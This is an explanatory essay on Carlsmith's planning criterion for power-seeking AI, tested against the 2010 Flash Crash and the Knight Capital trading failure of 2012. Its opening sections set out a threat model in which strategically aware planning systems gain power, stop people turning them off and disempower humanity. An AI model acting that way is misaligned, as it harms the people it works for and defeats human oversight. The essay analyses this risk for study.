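# Reactive trading algorithms, flash crashes and the planning criterion for dangerous AI

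## What does it mean to say that an AI system plans?

The planning criterion limits an argument about catastrophic AI risk to systems that use a model of the world to make plans and carry them out. Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made an argument of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021).

Financial markets are an awkward test case for the planning criterion. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within the hour, and on 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost a lot of money because of its own software. Fast programs following simple rules played a large part in both events, apparently without looking ahead. Whether that counts against the criterion depends on what planning is, and Carlsmith uses the word in a more specific sense than the everyday one.

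### The argument and the systems it concerns

Carlsmith's argument has six premises, each conditional on the ones before it. By 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems with three properties: advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do seek it but still look attractive to deploy.
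4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and with large effects, together causing more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

In April 2021 Carlsmith put the chance that all six premises hold at about 5%, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. He gave the first premise alone about a 65% chance.

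The three properties are distinct. *Advanced capability* means that a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that give real power to whoever excels at them, such as scientific research, hacking, political strategy or persuasion. *Agentic planning* means that the system uses models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. *Strategic awareness* means that those models are good enough to represent the effects of gaining and keeping power over people and the world. A strategically aware system could predict, about as well as a human could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off, and it would use those predictions in making its plans.

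Planning is on the list because the argument that ordinary objectives can lead to power-seeking depends on it. Money, computing resources and freedom from interference are useful whether the aim is to cure a disease or to corner a market. A system that compares actions by their predicted results can therefore choose power as a means, even though nobody gave it power as a goal. AI researchers call this tendency instrumental convergence. More control over a building might well help a thermostat keep a room closer to 20 degrees, but the thermostat never compares a future in which it has that control with one in which it doesn't. Carlsmith wants his definition to capture the kind of goal-directed thinking that makes the usefulness of power relevant to what a system does. He also thinks that harm from systems that do not seek power is easier to contain.

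### Carlsmith's definition

His paradigm is a certain kind of human thinking: planning a trip from New York to San Francisco and then taking it, or working out the safest way to cut down a tree and then cutting it down. He describes this thinking as having two parts:

- (a) a model of the world that represents how actions cause outcomes;
- (b) the use of that model to select actions whose outcomes rate highly by some set of criteria.

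The criteria are the objectives, and they can be complicated. Some algorithms carry out (a) and (b) explicitly, either by searching through possible sequences of actions and scoring the outcome of each, or by working backwards from a desired end state to a first step.

People dispute whether humans really do (a) and (b), and Carlsmith does not try to settle the matter. He assumes only that humans do something close enough that an observer can, at least sometimes, predict their behaviour by supposing that they do (a) and (b). He applies the same standard to AI systems, so a neural network with no recognisable search procedure still counts as a planner if what it does is close enough to (a) and (b) to justify the same predictions.

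This test is fairly easy to meet. An agentic planner need not maximise expected utility, plan in all circumstances, or have long-term goals. It can plan towards a single action and then stop. Its opportunities for action can be very narrow, so even a system that only answers questions may qualify. Carlsmith also allows that it may be hard to tell whether a given system is planning. This matters for trading programs because their owners tend to keep the code secret.

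Carlsmith's examples range from clear planners to clear non-planners. MuZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learns a model of a game (chess, Go, shogi or an Atari video game) and uses it to plan its moves. DeepMind's earlier programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero also plan, and so, as far as he understands them, do various self-driving cars. AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft, is a less clear case. It executes complex, flexible strategies over long stretches of play, but he considers it an open question whether it does anything close to representing the long-term consequences of its actions and choosing actions on that basis. He is similarly unsure about the language model GPT-3 and much animal behaviour. Thermostats, forest fires, balls rolling down hills and robots that twitch at random clearly do not plan.

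The forest fire is the most useful of these examples because it brings about one type of outcome quite reliably. If firefighters block one path, it may well spread along another. But nothing in the fire predicts where a path leads or chooses a path on that basis, so persistence is poor evidence of planning. Damage is not evidence of planning, since a fire that burns down a town fails Carlsmith's test and AlphaGo, which only plays Go, passes it.

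Passing the test does not make AlphaGo dangerous on Carlsmith's argument, which also requires the other two properties. AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because its model covers only the Go board. Carlsmith doubts that self-driving cars have it either. As he understands them, they combine route-finding on a rather impoverished map with short-term predictions about the road, though he adds that he has not looked into it.

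Humans do not always plan. Someone who touches a hot stove pulls the hand away by reflex, which Carlsmith describes as a basic "if-then" in the nervous system. He is wary of relying on this contrast, though, because all complex thought consists of many simpler steps. Finding if-thens inside a system therefore does not show that it isn't planning. Whether it is planning depends on how closely the whole process resembles planning a trip, which is a matter of degree along several dimensions. Carlsmith lists unclear thinking about such concepts among the most likely ways for arguments like his to mislead.

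### Being able to plan and acting on a plan

A system can be capable of planning and still not be planning when it acts. Carlsmith drew this distinction in a July 2024 post, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, and restated it in 2025 in the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*. In the essay, Carlsmith gives four "agency prerequisites" for the kind of power-seeking that worries him:

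- *Agentic planning*: the system can search over plans, choose among them by some criteria, and execute its choice.
- *Planning-driven behaviour*: in the case at hand, that process is what drives the system's behaviour.
- *Adequate execution coherence*: the system sticks to its plan well enough to carry it out. People who resolve to go to the gym every day often fail here.
- *Consideration of rogue options*: the search takes in plans for gaining power in ways that nobody intended.

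The condition on behaviour is the important refinement. A language model's ability to write a decent business plan does not show that it chose its words by predicting what they would bring about and preferring that result to the alternatives. The 2021 report had already excluded systems that merely generate plans. The later version applies the condition to each piece of behaviour separately, so one system can meet it in some actions and not in others, just as a person plans when booking a holiday but not when flinching from a hot stove.

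A trading firm can have a good world model even if its trading program only reacts and does not plan. For example, the firm might install an excellent forecaster of share prices alongside a program that places orders by a fixed rule and never uses the forecasts.

Carlsmith thought in 2025 that existing AI agents already planned, acted on their plans and followed them through, at least in weak forms. He found it harder to judge whether the plans they considered included rogue ones.

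### Reacting and planning, with numbers

A *reactive policy* is a rule that maps current or recent inputs to an action without comparing the predicted outcomes of alternative actions:

action = f(recent inputs)

A planner makes that comparison while it is running, which is what *lookahead* means. It relies on a *world model*, an internal representation that predicts how the environment will change, including in response to the system's own actions. For each available action the planner asks the model what would follow, scores the answer, and takes the action with the best score:

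action = the *a* with the highest score(model(situation, *a*))

Suppose two programs each have two minutes to sell 200 shares, and the price starts at $10.00. The reactive program follows a single rule. Each minute, it sells a tenth as many shares as the whole market traded in the minute before. The market traded 2,000 shares in the past minute, so the program sells all 200 at once.

The planner has a model of how its own sales affect the price. In the model, every 100 shares it sells within a minute lower the price of everything it sells in that minute by 5 cents, and the effect has worn off by the next minute. Selling all 200 shares now would bring in $9.90 a share, or $1,980. Selling 100 now and 100 a minute later would bring in $9.95 a share, or $1,990, so the planner splits the sale.

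If the planner also has a forecast that other people's selling will lower the price by 20 cents before the second minute, splitting the sale would bring in $995 for the first hundred shares and $975 for the second, or $1,970 in all. The planner therefore sells everything immediately instead. The reactive program sells 200 shares at once with or without the forecast, because it doesn't take the forecast as an input.

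A cleverer rule would close this gap as long as market conditions stayed the same. In this small market, splitting the sale pays whenever the forecast fall is less than 10 cents. A programmer could write "if the forecast fall is above 10 cents, sell everything, otherwise split", and the program would make the same sales as the planner. An observer could then predict the program well by treating it as a planner, and prediction is the standard that Carlsmith applies.

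However, the two programs can stop matching when conditions change. Suppose each 100 shares sold now lowers the sale price by 10 cents instead of 5, and the forecast fall is 15 cents. A planner with an up-to-date model splits the sale and gets $1,965. The program with the clever rule sells at once and gets $1,960. The programmer did the planning in advance for one set of conditions, and the program cannot redo it. This suggests that we can tell the two kinds of program apart in practice by changing what their actions would lead to, giving both the new information, and seeing which one changes its behavior.

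### Orders, liquidity and the firms that trade

Trading programs act by sending orders to an exchange. The exchange keeps unmatched orders in an *order book*, which shows how much traders are offering to buy and sell at each price. These are *limit orders*, which specify the worst price the sender will accept. A *market order* specifies no price and trades immediately against the best-priced orders in the book.

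Suppose buyers have offered to buy 500 shares at $9.99, 500 at $9.95 and 1,000 at $9.80, and someone sends a market order to sell 1,500. The first 500 shares sell for $9.99, the next 500 for $9.95 and the last 500 for $9.80, an average of about $9.91. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock-market regulator, warns investors in *Understanding Order Types* (2026) that parts of a large market order may trade at different prices and that the last traded price is no guarantee of the next one.

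A *stop-loss order* is about as purely reactive as a policy can be. It does nothing until the price reaches a chosen trigger, and then it becomes a market order. An owner of shares in the example might have set one at $9.85 to limit a loss. On a trading venue that uses the last sale price, the trade at $9.80 triggers the order, and the owner gets $9.80 or less, because the trigger doesn't guarantee the price of the sale that follows.

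*Liquidity* is the amount that people can buy or sell quickly without moving the price much. Traders often judge it by the depth of the book, the quantity waiting near the current price, but depth can mislead when new orders arrive as fast as trades use up the old ones. CME Group, which runs the largest US futures exchanges, gave an example in a 2025 analysis of that April's turmoil over US tariffs. Depth in its main share-index contract fell by 68% in a week, while volume on 7 April was 99% above the first-quarter average. Around the opening of the stock market, trading about $59 million of the contract within a second moved the price by 0.054%, against 0.021% three weeks earlier. Trading had become about two and a half times as expensive, which is less alarming than the fall in depth would suggest. CME has an interest in that conclusion, but depth and trading cost do measure different things.

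A *market maker* supplies liquidity by standing ready both to buy and to sell, at a selling price somewhat above the buying price. The difference pays for the risk of holding what other people wanted to sell. Strictly, according to the *Futures Glossary* of the CFTC, the US futures regulator, a market maker must buy when there are too many sellers and sell when there are too many buyers. People in the futures business also use the term loosely for anyone who habitually does this.

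A *futures contract* is an agreement to buy or sell something at a later date, at a price agreed now. The one that matters here is the E-mini, a cash-settled contract on the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash* that one E-mini is worth $50 times the index, or about $50,000 in early May 2010. Its price moves in steps of a quarter of an index point, worth $12.50 a contract. It trades in a single electronic order book, which fills the best-priced orders first and, among those at the same price, the earliest. Nobody in that market has a market maker's obligation to keep buying when prices fall.

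A fund that wants to sell thousands of E-minis cannot send one market order without selling at lower and lower prices, as the seller of 1,500 shares did. Instead it uses an *execution algorithm*, a program that splits a large order into small ones and sends them to the market over time. The two programs with 200 shares to sell were small execution algorithms, one reactive and one planning, so we can't tell from the name alone which kind a program is.

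The term *high-frequency trader* also leaves open whether a program plans. It refers to a firm whose programs trade very often, hold positions briefly and keep their inventory small. The *Electronic trading glossary* from FIA EPTA, a trade association, describes this as automated trading at a rate that only computers can sustain. Kirilenko and colleagues identified such traders from the exchange's records. They first selected accounts that never built up a large position in one direction and whose holdings kept returning to their usual level. Among these, they labelled the accounts with a markedly larger share of the trading High Frequency Traders and the rest Market Makers. An account's holdings and trading volume do not show whether it was running simple if-then rules or searching over forecasts, so either group could have included both kinds of program.

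## What happened in the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010?

The crash began in the E-mini market, according to the staffs of the CFTC and the SEC. Their final report, dated 30 September 2010, is the main document in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces most of the report's summary. Later researchers have mostly built on the staffs' account or disputed it. The report's times are for New York, an hour ahead of Chicago, where the E-mini trades.

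### The afternoon minute by minute

The market was under stress well before the crash. Traders were worried about Greek government debt, and at about 1 p.m. the euro began to fall sharply. By 2:30 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, was down about 2.5%. The value of buy orders waiting in the E-mini's order book had also fallen, from nearly $6 billion early that morning to $2.65 billion.

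At 2:32 a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. The staffs didn't name the company, but others soon identified it as Waddell & Reed. It owned many shares, and selling futures would offset some of its losses if share prices kept falling. Its execution algorithm aimed to sell at 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

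At first there were enough buyers for the contracts. Some were high-frequency traders, and some were investors who wanted to hold the contracts. Others were arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets. They bought E-minis in Chicago and at the same time sold shares, or units of SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 and trades like a share. This passed the selling pressure on to the stock market.

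The high-frequency traders built up a combined holding of about 3,300 contracts, close to the most they ever carry. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of them. They were trading heavily in both directions at the time, accounting for a third of all volume. As volume rose, the sell program sent orders faster. The E-mini and SPY each fell about 3% in those four minutes.

With few other buyers around, high-frequency traders then bought contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which the staffs called a "hot-potato" effect. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, their trades came to over 27,000 contracts, 49% of the market's volume, but they bought only about 200 more than they sold. The price dropped another 1.7%, to its low of 1,056. By then about $58 million of buy orders remained in the book, less than 1% of the morning's level.

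At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise. The sell program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, and it sold the other 40,000 as the price recovered, finishing at about 2:51. By 3:08 the E-mini was back near its level before the drop.

### How the 9% rule behaved

On a quieter day the same rule would have sold much more slowly. Kirilenko and colleagues counted about 2.4 million E-minis traded a day on 3–5 May, or roughly 5,900 a minute over 405 minutes of trading. At nine per cent of that volume, the rule would have sold about 530 contracts a minute and taken some two hours and twenty minutes to sell 75,000. Between 2:40 and 2:45 on 6 May, according to figures in CME Group's *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010), the market traded 247,653 contracts, or nearly 50,000 a minute.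 At that volume the rule would sell almost 4,500 a minute, about eight times as many, without anyone at Waddell & Reed having to decide to sell faster.

A volume target makes sense if heavy trading means that many people want to buy. On 6 May much of the volume came from traders reselling the same contracts to one another, so volume, the program's only input, rose while the market's capacity to absorb sales was collapsing.

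The same company had made a sale at least as large within the previous twelve months. That time it combined manual trading with several algorithms that took account of price, time and volume, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. On 6 May the whole order took about 20 minutes. The comparison is suggestive but not conclusive, because market conditions differed as well as the method.

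People close to the trade dispute the claim that the algorithm ignored price. Joe Flood reported in *Flash Crash Report Points Finger at Wrong Source of Big Trade* (October 2010) that the algorithm belonged to Waddell & Reed's broker, Barclays Capital, and had handled much larger trades without trouble. Eric Hunsader, founder of the market-data firm Nanex, told Flood that the trade data clearly showed the algorithm took price into account. The CFTC replied that its investigators had interviewed both the seller and the broker and stood by their own description of the algorithm.

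Accounts also differ on what types of orders the program sent. Nanex argued that it never sent an order that would trade immediately. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, two finance researchers who obtained data from Waddell & Reed, found that half its orders were market orders and half were limit orders. A program that sends limit orders uses prices in some way, but it could still be purely reactive. Neither side has described the program comparing the likely results of selling now and selling later.

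### From the index to single shares

The worst prices of the day came after the E-mini had turned upwards. At about 2:45 many firms' trading systems paused automatically because prices had moved beyond preset limits. Staff then had to decide whether to resume trading. They told investigators they had wondered whether the prices were data errors, whether exchanges would later cancel their trades, and whether there had been a catastrophe they hadn't yet heard about. Some firms offered worse prices or smaller quantities, and a significant number withdrew from the market altogether.

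Sell orders kept arriving, many of them small investors' stop-loss orders triggered by the fall. For some shares, the only buy orders left were *stub quotes*. Market makers in US shares had to quote both a buying and a selling price at all times, and those who didn't want to trade could comply by offering to buy at a cent and sell at $100,000. Some market orders traded at those prices. Shares in Accenture, a consulting firm, stood at about $40 at 2:46 and sold for one cent at 2:47:54, by CME Group's timings. By 2:50 they were back at $39.51. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from the shares' 2:40 levels.

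CME Group attributed much of this to differences between exchanges. The New York Stock Exchange had slowed trading in Accenture at 2:46:10, but orders could go to other exchanges that had not done so and had fewer buyers. Ananth Madhavan's *Exchange-Traded Funds, Market Structure, and the Flash Crash* (2012) supports a version of this explanation. Madhavan measured how widely trading in each security was spread across venues and found that these measures helped explain the extreme price movements.

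According to the staffs, every program did roughly what its owner had set it up to do. The sell program kept to its 9% target, the high-frequency programs kept their holdings small, and the safety pauses took firms out of a market they no longer understood. Engineers would call this an *interaction failure*, in which harm arises from how several systems respond to one another even though each works as designed. In a *malfunction*, one system fails to do what it was designed to do. People were also part of the interaction. A person chose the sell algorithm, and people decided to stay out of the stock market after the pauses, partly because they anticipated what could go wrong.

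### Did high-frequency traders cause it?

In a June 2010 survey of US financial advisers, over 80% named overreliance on computer systems and high-frequency trading as the main contributor to the day's volatility. Kirilenko and colleagues were well placed to test this because, through the CFTC, they had the exchange's record of every E-mini transaction on 3–6 May, including the accounts on both sides. The record covered more than 15,000 accounts.

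They used only the first three days to sort the short-term traders into 16 High Frequency Traders and a group of Market Makers. Since the sorting didn't depend on 6 May, the 16 could have behaved quite differently that day.

By most measures they didn't. Their share of trading volume was 34% on the earlier days and 29% on 6 May. On all four days their combined holdings stayed below about 4,000 contracts, so they could never have absorbed an order for 75,000. The main test was a regression that predicts, second by second, how their holdings change:

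Δy(t) = α + φ·Δy(t−1) + δ·y(t−1) + Σ β(i)·Δp(t−i) + error, for i from 0 to 20

Here y is the group's holding and Δp is the price change in each second. The equation relates the change in holdings to the previous change, the existing holding, and the price changes in the current second and the 20 seconds before it. On the earlier days δ was negative, so the traders tended to reduce whatever they held. Kirilenko's slides give the rate as 0.6% a second, fast enough to halve a holding in about two minutes. For the first few seconds after a price change, the traders also bought if the price had risen and sold if it had fallen. After about ten seconds they did the opposite.

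The researchers then let every coefficient take a different value during the fall, from 2:32:00 to 2:45:28. For the High Frequency Traders, only one price coefficient differed significantly from its usual value, and a joint test showed no significant change. For the Market Makers, the same test showed a change significant at the 1% level.

This is good evidence against the idea that high-frequency programs began behaving erratically. It is weaker evidence that nothing changed at all. The fall lasted only about 800 seconds, and a test on so little data can miss real differences. In his slides, Kirilenko described the traders as following the same strategy on 6 May but "faster".

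Traders can behave as usual and still make a crash worse. The slides state flatly that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash. In a 2011 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues added that the traders' responses to the selling had exacerbated volatility. Their 2014 draft said the traders had contributed to the crash by demanding to trade ahead of others. The final article reports only the narrower finding that their trading pattern did not change when prices fell.

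It also describes how High Frequency Traders often took the last orders at a price just before it moved, a habit that could do harm in a thin market. On 3–5 May they made 34% of all purchases from waiting sell orders, but bought 58% of the last 100 contracts sold this way before the selling price rose. They did much the same when the price moved down, and again on 6 May. This hardly matters to anyone else when the order book holds thousands of contracts near the current price, but on the afternoon of 6 May the book was nearly empty.

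The slides also give each group's purchases and sales during the fall and during the recovery, from 2:45:33 to 3:08. Subtracting sales from purchases gives the following net figures, in contracts:

| Group | Fall | Recovery |
|---|---:|---:|
| High Frequency Traders | +1,368 | −2,477 |
| Market Makers | +1,205 | −1,566 |
| Fundamental Buyers | +49,665 | +110,369 |
| Fundamental Sellers | −83,599 | −110,177 |
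| Opportunistic Traders | +31,446 | +3,909 |
| Small Traders | −85 | −58 |

Fundamental Buyers and Sellers are accounts that ended the day with a large position relative to their trading. Opportunistic Traders are most of the other accounts, including arbitrageurs. During the fall, the Fundamental Sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than the Fundamental Buyers bought, and the Opportunistic Traders bought nearly all of the difference at sharply lower prices. During the recovery, the Fundamental Sellers sold even more, but prices rose because buyers had come back. Kirilenko's last slide lists the reason for the buyers' delay as an open question.

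These results fit an interaction failure well. If the high-frequency programs followed fixed rules, the effects of those rules could still change with the state of the market. The results are not a fully independent check on the staffs' account, though, because the staffs based part of their E-mini narrative on an early version of the same research.

### Was the order too small to matter?

In a statement the day after the report's publication, CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, pointed out that 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume of 5.7 million. The seller sold more than half of them while the market was rising, and accounted for less than 5% of all sales in the three and a half minutes before the low, when the price fell fastest. Waddell & Reed said that the day's events involved "multiple issues that transcend the actions of any single market participant".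 Nanex said in Financial Planning's *Data Firm Blames High-Frequency Traders for Flash Crash* that Waddell & Reed's trades did not occur near the point where the crash started.

The 1.3% figure is the least convincing of these points. Most of the day's volume came from traders who bought and sold in roughly equal amounts, so it put little lasting pressure on the price. Net selling is a better comparison. By the staffs' figures, between 2:32 and 2:45 fundamental sellers sold about 80,000 contracts net and fundamental buyers bought about 50,000 net, leaving a gap of 30,000. The program sold 35,000, which is more than the gap. This shows that the order was large enough to matter, but it doesn't prove that the order caused the crash, because without those sales prices would have been higher and some buyers might have stayed away.

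The figure of less than 5% is harder to explain, because the program was aiming for 9%. It seems to have fallen behind just as the price fell fastest. Delay may be part of the reason, since 9% of the previous minute's volume is a smaller share of the current minute's when volume is climbing. Limit orders may also have contributed, because a sell order with a minimum price cannot trade once the market has dropped below it. Either way, other traders did most of the selling in the last few minutes. That fits the view that the program weakened the market and other traders' reactions produced the final plunge. It conflicts only with the claim that the program pushed the price all the way down by itself.

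CME Group was defending its own market. In its May analysis, it had suggested that the trouble came from mismatched rules among the stock exchanges, and in its October statement it said its own safeguards had worked as designed. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, took a broader view in *Crash Cart* (2010), saying there was "no one culprit".

### Broken links between markets

A large seller in Chicago can normally rely on buyers in New York too, because arbitrageurs connect the two markets. Menkveld and Yueshen argue in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* that this connection broke. When that happens, a seller can sell only to the buyers in its own market, which can be extremely expensive. Menkveld and Yueshen found that just before the crash, the prices of the same shares no longer matched across exchanges. According to a summary in INSEAD Knowledge, the shares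 in which arbitrage failed first were also the first to crash.

Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence suggestive, and it is hard to reconcile with the staffs' interviews, in which arbitrage firms said they were still buying E-minis and selling shares as the price fell. Both accounts could be right if some firms kept trading but did too little to keep E-mini and share prices in line. On this view, the crash was still an interaction failure, but it depended as much on some reactions stopping as on others amplifying the fall.

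Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin reconstructed the order book in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (2016) from every change in the ten best price levels on each side, timed to the millisecond. They judged the staffs' explanation consistent with the data, and they built a simulation in which a large sell order in an already unsettled market produces a flash crash without any news. In their model, the risk of a flash crash depends on the ratio of fast traders who use up liquidity to slower investors who trade on the value of companies.

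They also discovered that, as the crash began, reports of some SPY trades started to reach the public data feed late, so traders saw increasingly out-of-date prices. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the feed began to mark those trades as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. If traders withdrew because they could no longer trust the data, a malfunction in trade reporting caused part of the crash. But very fast trading could have caused both the delays and the crash, and the researchers call the finding preliminary. The staffs had concluded that data delays were not the primary factor.

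### The case against Navinder Sarao

In April 2015 US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London, of contributing to the crash by *spoofing* (CFTC, 2015). Spoofing means placing orders while intending to cancel them before they trade. A large sell order makes it look as though many people want to sell. Other traders may then lower their prices, and the spoofer can profit from the fall.

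Sarao did this with a program. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), it typically placed four to six exceptionally large sell orders at neighbouring prices, starting at least three or four price steps above the lowest price any seller was asking. Whenever the market moved, it moved the orders too, so that they stayed visible but almost never traded. On 6 May it ran for more than four hours and 25 minutes in total and changed its orders over 81,000 times, and only 81 contracts traded. The orders were worth between $170 million and just over $200 million and made up 20–29% of the sell side of the book.

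In November 2016 Sarao pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud, and in the CFTC's civil case a court ordered him to pay more than $38 million. He admitted to contributing to an extreme imbalance in the order book. According to the court's order, that imbalance contributed to a loss of liquidity, which, together with other events, contributed to the fall in prices. Sarao's admissions in the settlement are strong evidence of what he did, but much weaker evidence of how the whole market reacted, which he was in no position to know.

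The timing also complicates the CFTC's case, because Sarao's program cancelled its orders at 2:40, a minute before the steep fall began. If the orders had been holding the price down, cancelling them should have helped it recover. The CFTC therefore has to argue that the orders had already done damage, for example by creating an appearance of selling pressure that drove buyers away.

Steven Lofchie's *CFTC Publishes Appendix to Motion against Nav Sarao* described Terrence Hendershott's expert declaration supporting the case. Hendershott is a professor at Berkeley's business school. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin tested the underlying idea that a buildup of sell orders far from the current price affects later prices. They confirmed that such orders had built up in the hour before the crash, but found that similar imbalances had little or no effect on later prices on the other days they studied.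 They thought it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash, but could not rule it out, because nobody outside the trading firms knows which signals their programs were using, and some may have been monitoring the part of the order book where he placed his orders.

If the CFTC is right, Sarao's plan was one of the causes of the Flash Crash. The plan could work only because other traders, many of them programs, reacted to his orders in the book without knowing that they were fake. But he was not planning a crash, and Aldrich and colleagues argue that even if it would not have happened without him, neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen it.

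## What went wrong at Knight Capital on 1 August 2012?

Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault in one of its own programs. The firm was a market maker that handled orders for brokers such as TD Ameritrade and E-Trade, and it made up about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. The fullest account of the failure is the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which settled the regulator's case against the firm. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings, so no court tested them. The findings fit a statement Knight made the day after the failure, which appears in The Global Treasurer's *Knight Capital Suffers US$440m Trading Loss from Software Glitch* (2012). Knight said the trouble came from installing new trading software, which it had since removed.

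### Old code and a reused flag

The fault was in SMARS, the program that sent Knight's orders to the market. SMARS received a *parent order* from another part of Knight's systems and then sent smaller *child orders* until it had bought or sold the full amount.

SMARS had once included a function called Power Peg. A counter added up the shares that the child orders had bought or sold, and Power Peg stopped when the total reached the size of the parent order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to an earlier point in the SMARS code so that another application could use it. This disabled the counter in Power Peg, and nobody at Knight retested the function.

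In July 2012 Knight was preparing for the Retail Liquidity Program, a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors' orders that would start on 1 August. Knight's programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg in SMARS. They also reused the flag (a yes/no setting on an order) that had once started Power Peg, so that "yes" would now start the new code. This was safe only if Knight removed the old code from every server.

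SMARS ran on eight servers. Knight installed the new code on a few of them at a time, starting on 27 July, and a technician missed one. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work, and nobody did. On 1 August seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter.

### What the counter did

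Suppose a customer wants to buy 1,000 shares and the router buys them in lots of 100. Its rule is to send another order for 100 shares whenever the number of shares counted so far is below 1,000. If every lot trades in full, the router behaves like this:

| Shares actually bought | Count with the counter | Next step | Count without it | Next step |
|---:|---:|---|---:|---|
| 100 | 100 | Buy 100 more | 0 | Buy 100 more |
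| 900 | 900 | Buy 100 more | 0 | Buy 100 more |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | Stop | 0 | Buy 100 more |
| 1,100 | – | – | 0 | Buy 100 more |

The rule is the same with and without the counter, but without it there is no feedback about orders already filled. A thermostat would fail in much the same way if its thermometer were stuck at 15 degrees, because it would keep heating the room however hot the room became. Another part of Knight's order-handling system did detect that the parent orders were complete, but it had no way of sending that information to SMARS.

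SMARS sent millions of child orders for just 212 customer orders. In about 45 minutes these produced over 4 million executions, or completed trades, in 154 stocks, for a total of more than 397 million shares. Forty-five minutes is 2,700 seconds, so the averages were roughly:

- 4,000,000 ÷ 2,700 = 1,480 executions a second;
- 397,000,000 ÷ 2,700 = 147,000 shares a second;
- 4,000,000 ÷ 212 = 18,900 executions per customer order;
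- 397,000,000 ÷ 212 = 1.87 million shares per customer order.

The average trade was for about 99 shares, so the lots of 100 in the example are realistic. Each customer order led to about seven trades a second on average. At that pace, the router would have bought the 1,000 shares in about a second and a half. Without the counter, it would have bought nearly 1.9 million shares in 45 minutes.

### How the trades became a loss

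Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In the other 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it didn't own and would have to buy later. According to Nathaniel Popper (2012), in *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million*, Knight seems to have lost so much because its own buying had pushed prices up and it then had to sell the shares at lower prices. In the stocks it had sold, the reverse would have happened.

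The SEC's figures support this explanation. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. In one extreme case, Wizzard Software rose above $14 after closing at $3.50 the night before, according to *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* (2012). Knight's final loss was about 7% of the $6.65 billion in unwanted positions.

Knight first estimated its loss at $440 million. By October it had raised the figure to $461.1 million, of which $457.6 million was trading losses, according to WatersTechnology's *Algo Error Damage Apparent as Knight Releases Q3 Results*. That is about $170,000 a second, or $2.2 million for each customer order. Knight said the erroneous orders had not harmed its clients. Other people trading the same stocks got better or worse prices than they otherwise would have, depending on whether they were buying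 or selling.

### Why people didn't stop it

The first warnings came before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. From about 8:01, customers' orders for early trading caused an internal system to send automatic e-mails to a group of Knight staff. The e-mails mentioned SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". By 9:30 the system had sent 97 of them. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. Nobody used them to diagnose the problem after the market opened, either.

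Once trading began, the unwanted shares piled up in an account with a limit of $2 million. The limit was not connected to any automatic control, so SMARS could keep sending orders after the account exceeded it. If the positions had grown steadily to $6.65 billion, they would have passed $2 million within the first second, or in about eight seconds at a tenth of that pace. An automatic stop at the limit would therefore have prevented almost all of the loss. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups. It also had a safeguard against orders at extreme prices, but this did not cover orders that arrived before the opening and were meant for the opening auction, as these 212 were.

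To monitor its overall risk, Knight relied on people watching a program called PMON. Senior staff saw a large position building up at the opening. But PMON did not show the limits, so viewers had to know them already, and its figures became inaccurate when trading was heavy. The account where the position built up also held positions from several sources, which made it hard to tell where each had come from.

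Knight left the problem mainly to its technology staff, who searched for the cause while SMARS was still trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This brought Power Peg back on those servers, and because new customer orders still carried the flag, they set off the same runaway trading there too. Undoing the latest change is a reasonable first guess when trouble starts on the day new software goes into use. The SEC doesn't say when the staff made this change or how much it added to the loss.

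Knight could have stopped SMARS without finding the cause. But it had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, and it did not disable the program until about 10:15, according to Fortune's *Why Knight lost 440 million in 45 minutes* (2012). The sociologist Charles Perrow called systems like this "tightly coupled", meaning that a change in one part quickly affects many others. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) summarises Perrow's idea that trouble in such systems can grow before operators understand it well enough to respond.

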